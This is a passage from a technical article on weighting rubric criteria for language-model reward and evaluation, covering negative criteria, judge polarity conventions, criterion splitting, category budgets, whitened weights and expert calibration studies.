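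*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a training method that revises its rubrics as the model improves, clips each score, as Rao and Callison-Burch do. A developer who uses a clipped score can keep penalties at their full size by rewarding responses for avoiding a fault, or by using formula (b), which never falls below zero.

### Denominators that count only positive points

Formula (a) divides by the sum of the positive weights. With H at -10, that sum is 15, and an invented claim lowers the score by 10/15, or 0.67. If H becomes "states no unsupported fact" at +10, the sum rises to 25 and the same claim lowers the score by 0.40. The effect of every other criterion shrinks by the same factor. The dose criterion is worth 0.20 instead of 0.33, so hallucination still counts twice as much as the dose.

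GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the factor if the rubric is the only source of reward. But Fan and Yoon, for example, add a second reward, worth up to 0.3, for including facts that let a small reader model answer questions about the case. If the two rewards were simply added, an invented claim would lower the total by more than twice the second reward's maximum if H were a penalty, but by only a third more than that maximum if H rewarded avoidance. Rewording H would therefore change how much the rubric counts relative to the second reward, even though the weights within the rubric kept their ratios.

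Formula (a) is also undefined for a rubric that contains only penalties, because it would divide by zero. Rao and Callison-Burch score such rubrics with a separate rule, which starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the penalties incurred. Their framework also lets a judge abstain on a criterion, and one setting drops those criteria before applying the formula. If a judge abstained on all five positive criteria in the dosing rubric and marked H as not met, only the penalty would remain and the response would score 1. If the judge had instead marked the five criteria as not met, the response would score 0.

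### Credit for an empty answer

An empty response scores 0.48 under formula (b), mostly from credit for avoiding H. That credit is 10 of 25 points, or 0.40, the same as if H were reworded to reward avoidance. Each added penalty increases the credit. If the author added -10 for telling the patient to double up after a missed dose and -3 for recommending a brand, an empty response would score 25/38, or 0.66.

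In an unclipped sum, every rollout that avoids the same defects gets the same credit, so the credit cancels when rollouts are compared and creates no incentive to say nothing. The high floor does cause trouble when the absolute score is used. For example, a developer who kept all responses above 0.6 for further training would keep the empty one. A gate that removes the whole score also removes the credit for avoiding defects, so failing the gate lowers the score more than it would under a signed sum, where an empty response scores only 0.13.

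Fan and Yoon subtract the credit. They give each criterion a *reference value*, which is 0 if it describes a requirement and 1 if it describes a defect. A criterion counts as fulfilled when a response meets the requirement or avoids the defect, and the reward (before their further adjustments) is:

reward = (weights of fulfilled criteria - B) ÷ (sum of all weights - B)

All weights here are positive, and B is the sum of the weights with a reference value of 1. In the original dosing rubric, B is 10 and the weights total 25. A complete and faithful response gets (25 - 10)/15 = 1, and the same response with an invented claim gets (15 - 10)/15 = 0.33. These are the scores from formula (a), so avoiding every defect while doing nothing useful earns zero. This matters to Fan and Yoon because they later multiply the reward by a factor for the quality of the whole response, and that factor would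 otherwise also scale the credit for avoidance.

The denominator still depends on wording after B is subtracted. If H is worded as the avoidance, it becomes a requirement with a reference value of 0, B falls to zero, and the denominator rises from 15 to 25.

An empty response avoids only defects that involve saying something. If the author replaced criterion B with "fails to name the main contraindication" at -4, an empty response would incur the penalty.

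### How pipelines fix the meaning of "met"

In the most common convention, which comes from HealthBench, the judge reports only whether a criterion is true of the response. *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of rubrics, reproduces this instruction to the judge with an example in which a user asks whether smoking is good for you and the assistant correctly answers that it is bad. The criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", and the right verdict is false.

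Other projects reuse the instruction, including *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental-health subset of the benchmark, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with faulty rewards. The template's two examples of undesirable criteria both end in a verdict of false. The template states that a bad response should get true, but it has no example of a response that deserves a penalty.

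In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, the judge also sees the number of points next to each criterion, as in the original code. The minus sign might help a judge recognise that a criterion describes a fault, but it might also lead the judge to assess whether the response is good, which the instruction is meant to prevent. If a judge gives no readable answer after ten retries, the researchers exclude the case from the model's score rather than count the criterion as not met. Counting it as not met would deny the response points on a positive criterion and spare it a penalty on a negative one.

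A negative criterion may explain a fault by describing what a good answer would do, and a judge might then mark the criterion as met because the response did the good thing. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, tells the judge to treat such descriptions only as background and to look for the fault. The prompt also states whether each item is a negative criterion.

Tian and colleagues chose the opposite meaning for V-Rubrics. A verdict of 1 always means the response complied, so for a pitfall it means the response avoided the mistake. A verdict of 0 on a pitfall triggers the veto described earlier, and the negative weight only marks the item as a pitfall. A criterion worded as avoiding a mistake can therefore correctly have a negative weight here, although in a signed sum that weight would penalize responses that avoid the mistake.

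But the prompt that generates these rubrics defines a pitfall only as a common mistake to avoid, and does not specify whether the text should describe making the mistake or avoiding it. If the model wrote "claims that sales fell" and the judge read it literally, a response that made no such claim would get 0 and trigger the veto. Because of the veto, a reversed pitfall would do far more damage than one would expect from its weight of -1.

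Fan and Yoon use both meanings in one pipeline. Their training judge scores compliance, so a high score on a defect means that the response avoided it. When they adjust the weights between training stages, a separate judge reports whether the described behaviour is present, so a positive verdict on a defect means that the response has it. They give a formula for converting between the two:

compliance = b + (1 - 2b) × presence

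Here b is the reference value. For a requirement, compliance equals presence. For a defect, it equals 1 minus presence.

Anyone who reimplements this has to apply the conversion exactly once to verdicts that indicate presence and never to verdicts that already indicate compliance. In the dosing rubric, mistakenly converting the training judge's score for H would give the hallucinating response 1.00 and the faithful one 0.33. Fan and Yoon raise the weights of groups of criteria that the model often fails, so if the weight adjustment omitted the conversion, a model that never hallucinated would appear to fail H every time, and the penalty would grow for no reason.

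| Pipeline | What a positive verdict on a defect criterion means | How the defect lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench and its adaptations | The defect is present | A negative weight subtracts points |
| Gunjal and colleagues, training rule | The response avoids the defect | The response misses positive points |
| Tian and colleagues | The response avoids the defect | A veto cancels the credit |
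| Fan and Yoon, training judge | The response avoids the defect | The response misses points that the offset assumes |
| Fan and Yoon, weight adjustment | The defect is present | The conversion turns it into a failure |

A rubric can't move safely between rows of this table unless someone checks every negative criterion. Fan and Yoon's prompt for writing rubrics helps because it asks for polarity and importance in separate fields, so a program can choose the sign and the verdict convention without interpreting the wording.

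### Judge errors on negated criteria

Even a correctly signed criterion fails if the judge overlooks a negation. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tested judges that check whether an image matches a description, asking about the same elements in affirmative and negated form. Every judge agreed less with the correct labels on the negated form. Among the six instruction-tuned judges, chance-corrected agreement fell by between 7.8 and 18.8 points. The two largest lost 7.8 and 16.9 points, so size did not reliably prevent the drop.

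A judge that handles negation correctly should reverse its answer when the question is negated. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 77.5% of elements and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for only 40.7%. The smaller model mostly repeated its affirmative answer.

These rates may not apply to judges of text, but they show how much the avoidance wording could distort the reward. Suppose a judge always recognises an invented claim under H's original wording, and reverses its verdict for the avoidance wording with probability f, whatever the response. The average gap between a faithful response and a hallucinating one is then 10 × (2f - 1) points instead of 10. If f is 77.5%, the gap is 5.5 points. If f is 40.7%, it is -1.9, so the criterion would reward hallucination on average even though its author had made no mistake.

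The error rates available for text judges mostly come from positive criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose datasets had only positive weights, found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked criteria as met in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and as not met in 6.8%. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also used only positive weights, although its software had separate definitions for negative criteria.

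These rates don't show what the same judges would do with H. If GPT-4o-mini tends to answer "met" whatever the question, it would penalize hallucination too often. If it tends to favor the response, it would penalize hallucination too rarely. On a positive criterion, both tendencies produce the same error, a wrong "met". A developer can tell them apart by having people label a few dozen verdicts on negative criteria and comparing how often the judge is wrong when it answers "met" and when it answers "not met".

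Fan and Yoon report a related weakness. They took 1,000 training responses that a judge had credited for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that earned the credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements instead, the judges kept the credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, so removing the essential content made surprisingly little difference. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but the error rates are too high for that to be a likely explanation. The test covered only positive requirements. A penalty for "fails to name the main contraindication" also depends on noticing that something is missing, so these judges would probably let many omissions pass.

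The instructions for uncertain cases can also make the two wordings of H score differently. In *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on the treatment of a throat cancer, a judge may mark an error criterion as met only if it can point to the offending content in the response, unless the error is an omission. For a positive requirement, the judge must answer "not met" if the response is vague or only partly satisfies it. A doubtful claim therefore loses no points if H is a penalty, but if H is a reward for avoiding the error, the response could lose 10 points over the same doubt.

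The original wording at -10 seems the better choice for H when the pipeline doesn't clip scores. The judge has to find one invented claim and can quote it, whereas with "states no unsupported fact" it must check every claim in the response and also interpret a negation. The original wording could still be simpler, since "states a fact the source does not support" also contains a negation. "Adds a claim that is missing from the source" describes the same defect and takes the same weight.

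## How the number and overlap of criteria shift the weighting

A category's influence grows with the number of criteria in it, so a rubric can stop reflecting its author's priorities even when every criterion has the right sign. In the dosing rubric, correctness accounts for 9 of the 15 positive points, or 60%. If a colleague adds three style criteria worth 2 points each ("uses bullet points", "keeps sentences under 20 words" and "closes with a friendly line"), correctness falls to 9 of 21 points, or 43%, even though nobody has changed an existing weight.

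The dose criterion is still worth two and a half times as much as the headings criterion, so an author who compares criteria in pairs won't notice the change. The table shows what happens to the four rollouts if every rollout that met the original style criteria also meets the new ones.

| Rollout | Score (a), three style criteria | Advantage | Score (a), six style criteria | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
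| Complete and faithful | 1.00 | +1.43 | 1.00 | +1.63 |
| Correct, but long, dense and without headings | 0.60 | +0.25 | 0.43 | -0.61 |
| Well presented, but no dose or contraindication | 0.40 | -0.35 | 0.57 | -0.05 |
| The breakfast rollout | 0.07 | -1.33 | 0.33 | -0.98 |

Training now pushes the model away from the correct but plain rollout more strongly than from the one with no medical facts. The hallucination penalty's share of the scoring mass also falls from 40% to 32%.

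Deriving the weights from pairwise comparisons doesn't prevent this. At a fixed ratio of 2, that method gave correctness 40% of the weight and style 32%. With six tied style criteria, the same judgements give correctness 31% and style 49%.

### Why the drift tends to favour style

Presentation is easy to split into small checks. An author can write separate checks for whether headings exist, are descriptive and are consistent, but only one for whether a dose is right.

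The clearest published example is a rubric for financial spreadsheets. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks with 129 criteria. Its Formatting category has 36 criteria and its Accuracy category has 3. Five of the formatting criteria concern column widths and row heights, while a single accuracy criterion covers every numerical answer in the workbook, and one task has 130 such answers.

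The finance experts who wrote the rubric gave each criterion 12, 5, 2 or 1 points according to its importance. If they had added these up, formatting would have accounted for 92 of the 477 points (19%) and accuracy for only 22 (5%), because even a 12-to-1 scale wouldn't have made up for the difference in the number of criteria.

Automatic methods can add to the problem. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have a language model split any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses satisfy, because they consider it too broad to separate good responses from better ones. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The rule gives more criteria to whatever the sample models already do well, which often includes presentation. Shen and colleagues warn that aggressive splitting can produce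 criteria that track the samples' stylistic quirks, and they stop once 15 proposals have been rejected as redundant or misaligned.

An author who lists criteria as they come to mind, with no limit on any category, will probably write too many about presentation, but this drift isn't inevitable. Tian and colleagues told their rubric writer to devote most criteria to faithfulness, and it did. A long medical answer may also contain more checkable facts than features of style.

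### Duplicated and merged criteria

Two criteria that describe the same behaviour reward it twice. Yang and colleagues give an example in which three overlapping criteria reward a response for making one recommendation. Under uniform weights, that response scores higher than a more informative one that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks.

Duplicating an important criterion also distorts the weighting. If someone adds "states the right number of milligrams" to the dosing rubric at +5, a correct dose earns 10 points instead of 5. The rubric's author intended the 10-point penalty for hallucination to be twice the credit for a correct dose, but now the two are equal.

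Duplicates are hard to spot when they sit in different parts of a long rubric. In MBABench-2.0, "Structure fits purpose" is the only criterion in one category, while "Best-fit structure for stated purpose" belongs to another. The second sets a higher standard, but a badly organised workbook would probably fail both. The rubric's author can check for duplicates by asking whether a response could reasonably meet one criterion and fail the other. If it couldn't, the author should delete one and, if the behaviour deserves more credit, explicitly raise the other's weight.

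Merging criteria has the opposite effect. Suppose the author combines the dose and the contraindication into "gives the correct dose and names the main contraindication", and gives the merged criterion the dose's 5 points. Correctness falls from 60% of the positive points to 5 of 11, or 45%. Giving the merged criterion all 9 points keeps the share at 60%, but a response with the right dose and no contraindication then earns none of them.

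The accuracy criterion in MBABench-2.0 gives one verdict on a whole workbook, so a workbook with 129 correct answers out of 130 fails just as one with none does. That may suit a benchmark of professional work, where one wrong figure can spoil a valuation, but a model in training would get no credit for improving from 50 correct answers to 100. A merged criterion that crosses categories is even worse, because you can't tell from the score which part failed. A response that fails "gives the correct dose in plain language" may have given the wrong dose, or it may have given the right dose in difficult words.

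### The splitting bias in decision analysis

So far, the points for each criterion have stayed fixed while the list grew. An author who sees the whole list could compensate by giving each small criterion fewer points. Tests by decision analysts show that people generally don't compensate enough. This tendency to give an objective more total weight when it appears in parts is called the *splitting bias*.

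*The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports the original experiment, in which people weighted the same three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The bias appeared with several weighting techniques but was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived weights from judgements of whole options. By analogy, fitting rubric weights to ranked responses should be less prone to this bias than assigning points one criterion at a time.

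Later experiments found an effect in the same direction. In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) reviewed five studies of splitting, all of which found a difference between split and unsplit objectives. Alam, Islam and Biswal (1994) found the effect in a choice between schools using the analytic hierarchy process, which supplies the mathematics for Yang and colleagues' pairwise method.

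The size of the effect is harder to determine. Marttunen and colleagues report that, averaged over a large group, the weight of a single objective tends towards 1/n, where n is the number of objectives. If people followed that rule exactly, splitting one of three objectives in two would raise its share from 33% to 50%. But *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) objects that averages tend towards even weights anyway and don't describe any individual. Pöyhönen then took part in an experiment on individuals, and *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) reports that their weights did change with the structure of the list. The 50% figure is therefore better read as an illustration of how large the bias could be than as an estimate for one author.

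One of the two main explanations is that people start from equal weights and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, a study of employees at an electric utility, supports this explanation. Suppose the dosing author wants correctness to have 60% of the positive weight but moves only halfway there from an equal split. With two correctness criteria and three style criteria, correctness starts at 40% and ends at 50%. With six style criteria instead of three, it starts at 25% and ends at 42.5%.

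*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* gives the other explanation, which is that people's numbers mostly reflect rank. Someone who always gives the least important criteria 2 points each will give six of them 12 points in total, however little each one matters.

Warning people about the bias does not reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. Marttunen and colleagues count it among the studies in which the bias appeared even though participants had been told to avoid it. In one experiment, however, Pöyhönen found that understanding the method better reduced such biases. It is more dependable to have people weight the main objectives before they see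 the parts, which some analysts have tried.

### A fixed budget for each category

Poeltl and colleagues build this precaution into their formula. Their experts gave each of the 12 categories a fixed percentage of the score, and the criteria in a category divide that percentage among themselves:

weight of a criterion = (its points ÷ points of all applicable criteria in its category) × category budget

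The table compares the budgets of five categories with the shares they would have if the points were simply added up.

| Category | Criteria | Share from adding points | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 4.6% | 19.0% |
| Formulas | 10 | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| Formatting | 36 | 19.3% | 9.5% |
| Structure | 27 | 21.2% | 14.0% |
| Purpose and scope | 1 | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The three accuracy criteria have 12, 5 and 5 points and share a budget of 19% of the whole score. The 12-point criterion, for final calculations, therefore gets 12/22 of that 19%, or 10.36% of the whole score. Without the budget it would get 2.5%.

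Poeltl and colleagues make one adjustment before dividing the budget. They multiply the points of nine criteria by 0.35 because an agent can largely meet those criteria by keeping what was already in the input workbook. This moves weight only within a category.

The budget also keeps each category's share the same when a criterion doesn't apply. Between 105 and 126 criteria apply to each task. In the Assumptions category, a criterion requiring a single start date for the whole model normally has a weight of 2.94%. If a small workbook doesn't need named inputs, the criterion about them drops out and the start-date criterion rises to 3.21%, but the category still totals 7%.

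The dosing rubric would have budgets of 9 points for correctness, 6 for style and 10 for the hallucination penalty. Six equal style criteria would then get 1 point each. The correct but plain rollout scores 0.60 again, and all four rollouts regain their original advantages.

Budgets can give too much weight to criteria in small categories. If the only style criterion that applied to a prompt were about headings, it would take all 6 style points and outweigh the dose criterion. A similar problem arises when decision analysts assign weights in stages. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 environmental and energy decisions and found that weights seem sensitive to whether some branches have fewer sub-objectives than others. People avoid giving a main objective a very low weight, so if it has few sub-objectives, each gets a large weight. A rubric author can prevent this by capping the points for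 any one criterion and leaving the rest of the budget unused.

A criterion's weight also depends on its category. "Currency stated" is a formatting criterion with 5 points, which gives it about 0.5% of the score when every criterion applies. Under Accuracy, the same 5 points would give it 3.5%. Because each category has its own share of the score, a criterion duplicated in another category still counts twice.

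A budget controls shares of the score but doesn't create strict priority among criteria. Poeltl and colleagues note that an agent could submit the input workbook unchanged and score around 50%. Their main measure is instead a pass rate, which requires every final answer to be correct and limits the number of other violations. The best agent passed only 16% of the tasks.

### Reducing the weight of correlated criteria

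Shen and colleagues deal with overlap without any categories. They look at how the verdicts on different criteria vary together, and give less weight to criteria that tend to agree. Their starting point is an upper limit on the chance that a rubric prefers the worse of two responses:

chance of error ≤ exp(-½ × (wᵀμ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw))

Here w is the list of weights, and μ measures how well each criterion picks out the better response. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the criteria's errors vary, individually and together. When criteria share the same errors, the denominator grows and the limit gets worse.

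If μ were known, the best weights would be proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Estimating μ takes responses with human preferences, which developers often don't have. Shen and colleagues instead assume that the useful signal is spread evenly over the criteria once their correlations have been removed. That leads to what they call whitened uniform weights:

w ∝ Σ^(-1/2) 1

The 1 stands for a column of ones. A judge marks a set of unlabelled responses on every criterion. A program then calculates the covariance matrix of the verdicts, takes its inverse square root and adds up each row. The weights are the rescaled row totals.

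The formula only partly corrects for duplicates. If two criteria almost always get the same verdict and a third is independent of both, the duplicates together get about 1.4 times the weight of the third, compared with twice its weight under uniform weighting. Three near-duplicates together get about 1.7 times the weight of an independent criterion.

Shen and colleagues tested the weights with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges. JudgeBench here has 350 pairs of responses, and PPE has about 10,200 human preferences. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the better response.

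| Weights | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | PPE, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama | PPE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Uniform | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Assigned by a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Whitened uniform | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Most of the improvement on JudgeBench with GPT-4o came from better criteria, since uniform weights gained 14.4 of the 17.7 points. The lead over assigned weights on JudgeBench is 0.9 points, or about three pairs. The 1.1-point lead on PPE is more convincing because it amounts to over a hundred pairs.

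Better evidence that the method handles overlap comes from letting the splitting run longer. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit on rejected proposals from 15 to 20, JudgeBench accuracy with GPT-4o fell from 70.0% to 66.3% under uniform weights and from 72.4% to 67.1% under assigned weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% under whitened weights.

Shen and colleagues also trained two small models on 4,000 prompts from real conversations. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, Qwen3-4B scored 82.8 with whitened weights, 81.3 with uniform weights and 80.6 with assigned weights. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.1, 68.6 and 68.0, in the same order. They report that the training reward rose by up to 160%, but each method measured reward with its own rubric, so that figure is little help in judging which model improved most. Whitened weights also beat uniform weights in the training runs by Yang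 and colleagues.

The main objection is that criteria can correlate without being redundant. Careful responses tend to get several things right at once, so a vital criterion may correlate with many others while measuring something they don't. Suppose that half of all responses give the correct dose, half name the contraindication and half use plain language. The last two are uncorrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.5 with the dose. The formula gives the dose a relative weight of 0.54 and the other two 0.92 each, so plain language counts for 1.7 times as much as the dose.

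The weight can even be negative. Suppose a rubric has five unrelated criteria, each met by half of the responses, and a sixth for giving the correct dose, which a response meets exactly when it meets at least three of the other five. The formula then gives the dose a weight of -0.34 and each of the others 1.22, so a correct dose lowers the reward. Shen and colleagues define their rubric reward with non-negative weights, but the formula doesn't guarantee them, so a developer has to check for negative ones.

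A criterion's weight also depends on how often responses meet it. Other things being equal, a criterion that 90% of responses meet gets 1.7 times the weight of one that half of them meet, because its verdicts vary less. Unless the developer adds a correction, the inverse exists only if there are more scored responses than criteria. The eight responses that Shen and colleagues sample when writing a rubric would not be enough for one with 20 criteria.

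Shen and colleagues recommend the method for open-ended tasks where no criterion dominates, and weights assigned by a language model otherwise. The dosing rubric should therefore use weights from a language model, since the dose and the hallucination penalty should dominate. Its author could still use the correlations to find possible duplicates. If the verdicts on the dose and the contraindication nearly always agreed, the author would have reason to reread both criteria, but would keep both at full weight because a patient needs both pieces of information.

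## How well expert-written weights follow expert judgement

Correlations between verdicts can't show which criteria matter, so most rubrics depend on their author's sense of importance. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) tested that sense most directly in *RIFT*. They had a panel vote on how essential each criterion was in 60 rubrics written by people, then compared the votes with the rubrics' weights. The rubrics came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as reviewing how an ambulance service handled heart attacks, and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line programming.

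On average, the weights agreed weakly with the panel's votes on how essential each criterion was. Ten rubrics showed *anti-calibration*, a negative rank correlation between the two, which means they tended to give more points to criteria the panel considered less essential. The result has some serious weaknesses, which are clear only from how Qi and colleagues calculated it.

### Nine ways for a rubric to fail

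The test is part of a larger project to classify the faults of rubrics. Three experts wrote critiques of 85 rubrics in four rounds. GPT-5.2 proposed categories from the first critiques, and the experts revised them by hand. The final taxonomy has nine failure modes, shown here with invented examples from the dosing rubric.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Explains the dose well" |
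| Ungrounded verification | "Gives the correct dose", when the judge can't see the source |
| Non-atomic | "Gives the correct dose in plain language" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about the contraindication |
| Rigid | "Uses exactly three headings" |
| Redundant criteria | A second criterion for the number of milligrams |
| Hackability | "Uses the word 'dose' at least five times" |
| Misaligned | "Compares the drug's price with its rivals'" |
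| Miscalibrated weighting | Headings worth more than the dose |

Only the last of these is about the weights themselves, but two others also distort the weighting. A missing criterion effectively has a weight of zero, and a redundant one causes the double counting described earlier. Using an earlier version of the taxonomy, the experts found that 47% of human-written rubrics and 37% of model-written ones were missing criteria, and that about a quarter of each had redundant criteria.

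That earlier version covered eight failure modes, none of them about weights. Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of its labels, but we have no figure for how often experts would agree that a rubric's weights are miscalibrated.

Qi and colleagues define miscalibrated weighting mainly by how much of the score a response can keep after failing a core requirement. Their example is a memo on whether to freeze something called Palisade for external review. In the good rubric, the right recommendation earns 5 points, an error figure 3 and the correct filename 1, so a memo with the wrong recommendation can keep 4 of 9 points, or 44%. In the bad rubric, the filename, the error figure and clear headings earn 5 points each and the recommendation earns 1, so the same memo can keep 15 of 16 points, or 94%.

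### Four statistics for the dosing rubric

The *content validity ratio*, or CVR, turns the panel's votes on a criterion into a number. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed it in 1975:

CVR = (votes for "essential" - half the panel) ÷ (half the panel)

It runs from -1, when nobody considers the criterion essential, to +1, when everybody does. A panel of five can produce only six values. The table shows an invented vote on the dosing rubric.

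| Criterion | Absolute weight | Votes for "essential" | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, no unsupported facts | 10 | 5 | +1.0 |
| A, correct dose | 5 | 5 | +1.0 |
| B, contraindication | 4 | 4 | +0.6 |
| S2, plain language | 2 | 3 | +0.2 |
| S3, under 200 words | 2 | 1 | -0.6 |
| S1, headings | 2 | 0 | -1.0 |

*Ordering calibration* is the rank correlation between the weights and the CVRs. Here it is +0.92, using Spearman's formula. It is below 1 because the panel's ratings gave different CVRs to the three style criteria, which have equal weights, and the same CVR to hallucination and the dose, which have different weights.

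*Core weight share* is the proportion of the weight on core criteria, which are those with a CVR above zero. Here H, A, B and S2 have 21 of the 25 points, or 0.84. The threshold is lenient, because a criterion would pass half the time if every member voted by tossing a coin.

*Failure score retention* is the share of the score that a response keeps when it fails a core criterion and meets everything else. A response that fails only on the dose keeps 20 of 25 points, or 0.80, and one that fails only by hallucinating keeps 0.60.

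These calculations use absolute weights, so all the statistics would stay the same if a wrong sign turned H into a reversed criterion. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure penalties, gates or other non-additive rules. A hallucinating response, for instance, keeps 0.33 of the score under formula (a) but nothing under a veto.

The CVR also measures how many members consider a criterion essential, not how much it matters to them. All five members of a panel might consider the right filename essential but want it to count for only one point. If only four considered the main recommendation essential, the filename would have the higher CVR. An author who sensibly gave the recommendation more weight would then lower the correlation.

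### Results on the 60 human-written rubrics

Ordering calibration averaged +0.195, clearly above zero (95% confidence interval roughly 0.11 to 0.28). This means that when the panel rated one of two criteria more essential, that criterion also had the higher weight in somewhat under 60% of cases, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance.

Qi and colleagues could calculate the correlation for only 48 rubrics. In the other 12, every criterion received the same CVR, so there was no ranking to compare with the weights. Ten of the 48 correlations (21%) were negative.

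Core weight share averaged 0.835, so most of the points went to criteria that the panel considered essential. Failure score retention averaged 0.950, slightly worse than for the bad memo rubric, but a high value may only mean that a rubric is long. These rubrics had about 14 criteria each, and failing one of 14 equally weighted criteria would still leave 93% of the score.

To check that the statistics respond to bad weights, the researchers then deliberately damaged 35 rubrics. They reduced the weights of all core criteria by a common factor and gave the points to the other criteria, leaving the wording and the total unchanged. They did this to each rubric at three strengths, producing 105 damaged versions. The table shows the average statistics for these versions and what the same procedure does to the dosing rubric.

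| Share of all weight moved | None | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 rubrics: ordering calibration | +0.19 | -0.52 | -0.56 | -0.56 |
| 35 rubrics: core weight share | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 35 rubrics: failure score retention | 0.956 | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| Dosing rubric: ordering calibration | +0.92 | +0.03 | -0.44 | -0.44 |
| Dosing rubric: core weight share | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
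| Dosing rubric: score kept without the dose | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The correlation stops falling once every minor criterion outweighs every core one, because moving more points no longer changes the order. The other two statistics still vary with the size of the shift.

Moving a quarter of the total weight off the core criteria lowered core weight share from 0.717 to 0.471, close to the 0.467 that subtraction predicts. This is a useful check of the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that the statistics can find an author's mistakes, because the same votes were used both to choose which criteria lost weight and to judge the result.

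Qi and colleagues used 17 signals to detect faults in a rubric, such as how relevant its criteria are to the task and whether they overlap. When only the weights changed, just one signal responded, and it was the only one whose formula includes the weights. A developer can therefore review the wording of every criterion thoroughly and still miss that the rubric gives headings more weight than the dose.

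### The panel consisted of model personas

According to the study's appendix, GPT-5.5 cast all five of the panel's votes in these results. For each task, it wrote five one-line expert profiles and then voted in each role. For the ambulance review, the roles were a medical director, a senior paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. The instructions for each role differed only in the profile. The description of the results nevertheless calls the panel "real", which suggests five people.

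The experiment therefore compares human weights with a language model's judgements, and where the two conflict, the human author may be right. A cardiologist who gives a technical detail many points may be using knowledge that GPT-5.5 lacks, whichever persona it is given. The five personas' judgements also aren't independent, because they share the model's errors.

Some profiles also bias the vote. For one programming task, the panel included a "standard-library enforcer", whose role was to decide which criteria were essential for enforcing a ban on outside code libraries. A persona like that will probably call the criterion about the ban essential even if it is a minor part of the task.

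The personas also readily judged criteria essential. Qi and colleagues could run the damage test only on rubrics with both core and non-core criteria, which excluded 25 of the 60. The averages for all 60 rubrics and for the remaining 35 imply a core weight share of 1.00 in the excluded 25, so a majority of the personas apparently considered every criterion in them essential. At least 13 of these 25 are among the 48 rubrics with a correlation, and in those rubrics the ranking of criteria depends entirely on which ones drew one or two dissenting votes.

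The researchers repeated part of their work with three other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Average CVR again dropped sharply for criteria rewritten to be hackable, rigid or misaligned. They did not recheck the correlation between votes and weights, so the count of ten negative rubrics depends on GPT-5.5 alone.

### Ten negatives are about what chance would produce

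A rank correlation over a dozen criteria is a noisy quantity. If weights and votes were unrelated, its standard deviation for a rubric of n criteria would be:

1 ÷ √(n - 1)

This is 0.30 for 12 criteria and 0.28 for 14. Qi and colleagues report a t-value of 4.44 for the average of +0.195 over 48 rubrics, which allows us to work out how much the rubrics actually varied:

standard deviation = 0.195 × √48 ÷ 4.44 = 0.30

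The observed spread is close to what noise alone would produce. If every author followed the panel's idea of importance to the same modest degree, with a true correlation of +0.195, and the measured correlations had a spread of 0.30, about 12 of the 48 rubrics would still have negative correlations by chance. The study found 10.

Some authors may really have had the order backwards. The average rubric probably had between 14 and 15 criteria, which implies noise of about 0.27, slightly too little to explain all the variation. Even if the rest came entirely from real differences between authors, only about four of the 48 would have a truly negative relationship.

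In these ten rubrics, the weights correlate negatively with the panel's votes, so training on them would favour what that panel ranked lower. But a second panel might well pick out a different ten, so this result doesn't show that a fifth of expert authors weight their rubrics backwards. The correlation would have to fall below about -0.54 for a rubric of 14 criteria, or about -0.89 for the six-criterion dosing rubric, to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level.

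The low average is better supported than the count of negatives, but it too has several possible causes. The rubric authors may have chosen poor weights, the personas may have voted badly, or "essential" may not mean the same thing as "worth many points".

### Authors adjust too little for the range

Decision analysts have spent decades studying how people assign weights, and their experiments suggest where a rubric author might go wrong. None of the experiments described below involved rubric authors. The participants, mostly students, weighted things like apartments and bus routes, so the findings apply to rubrics only by analogy.

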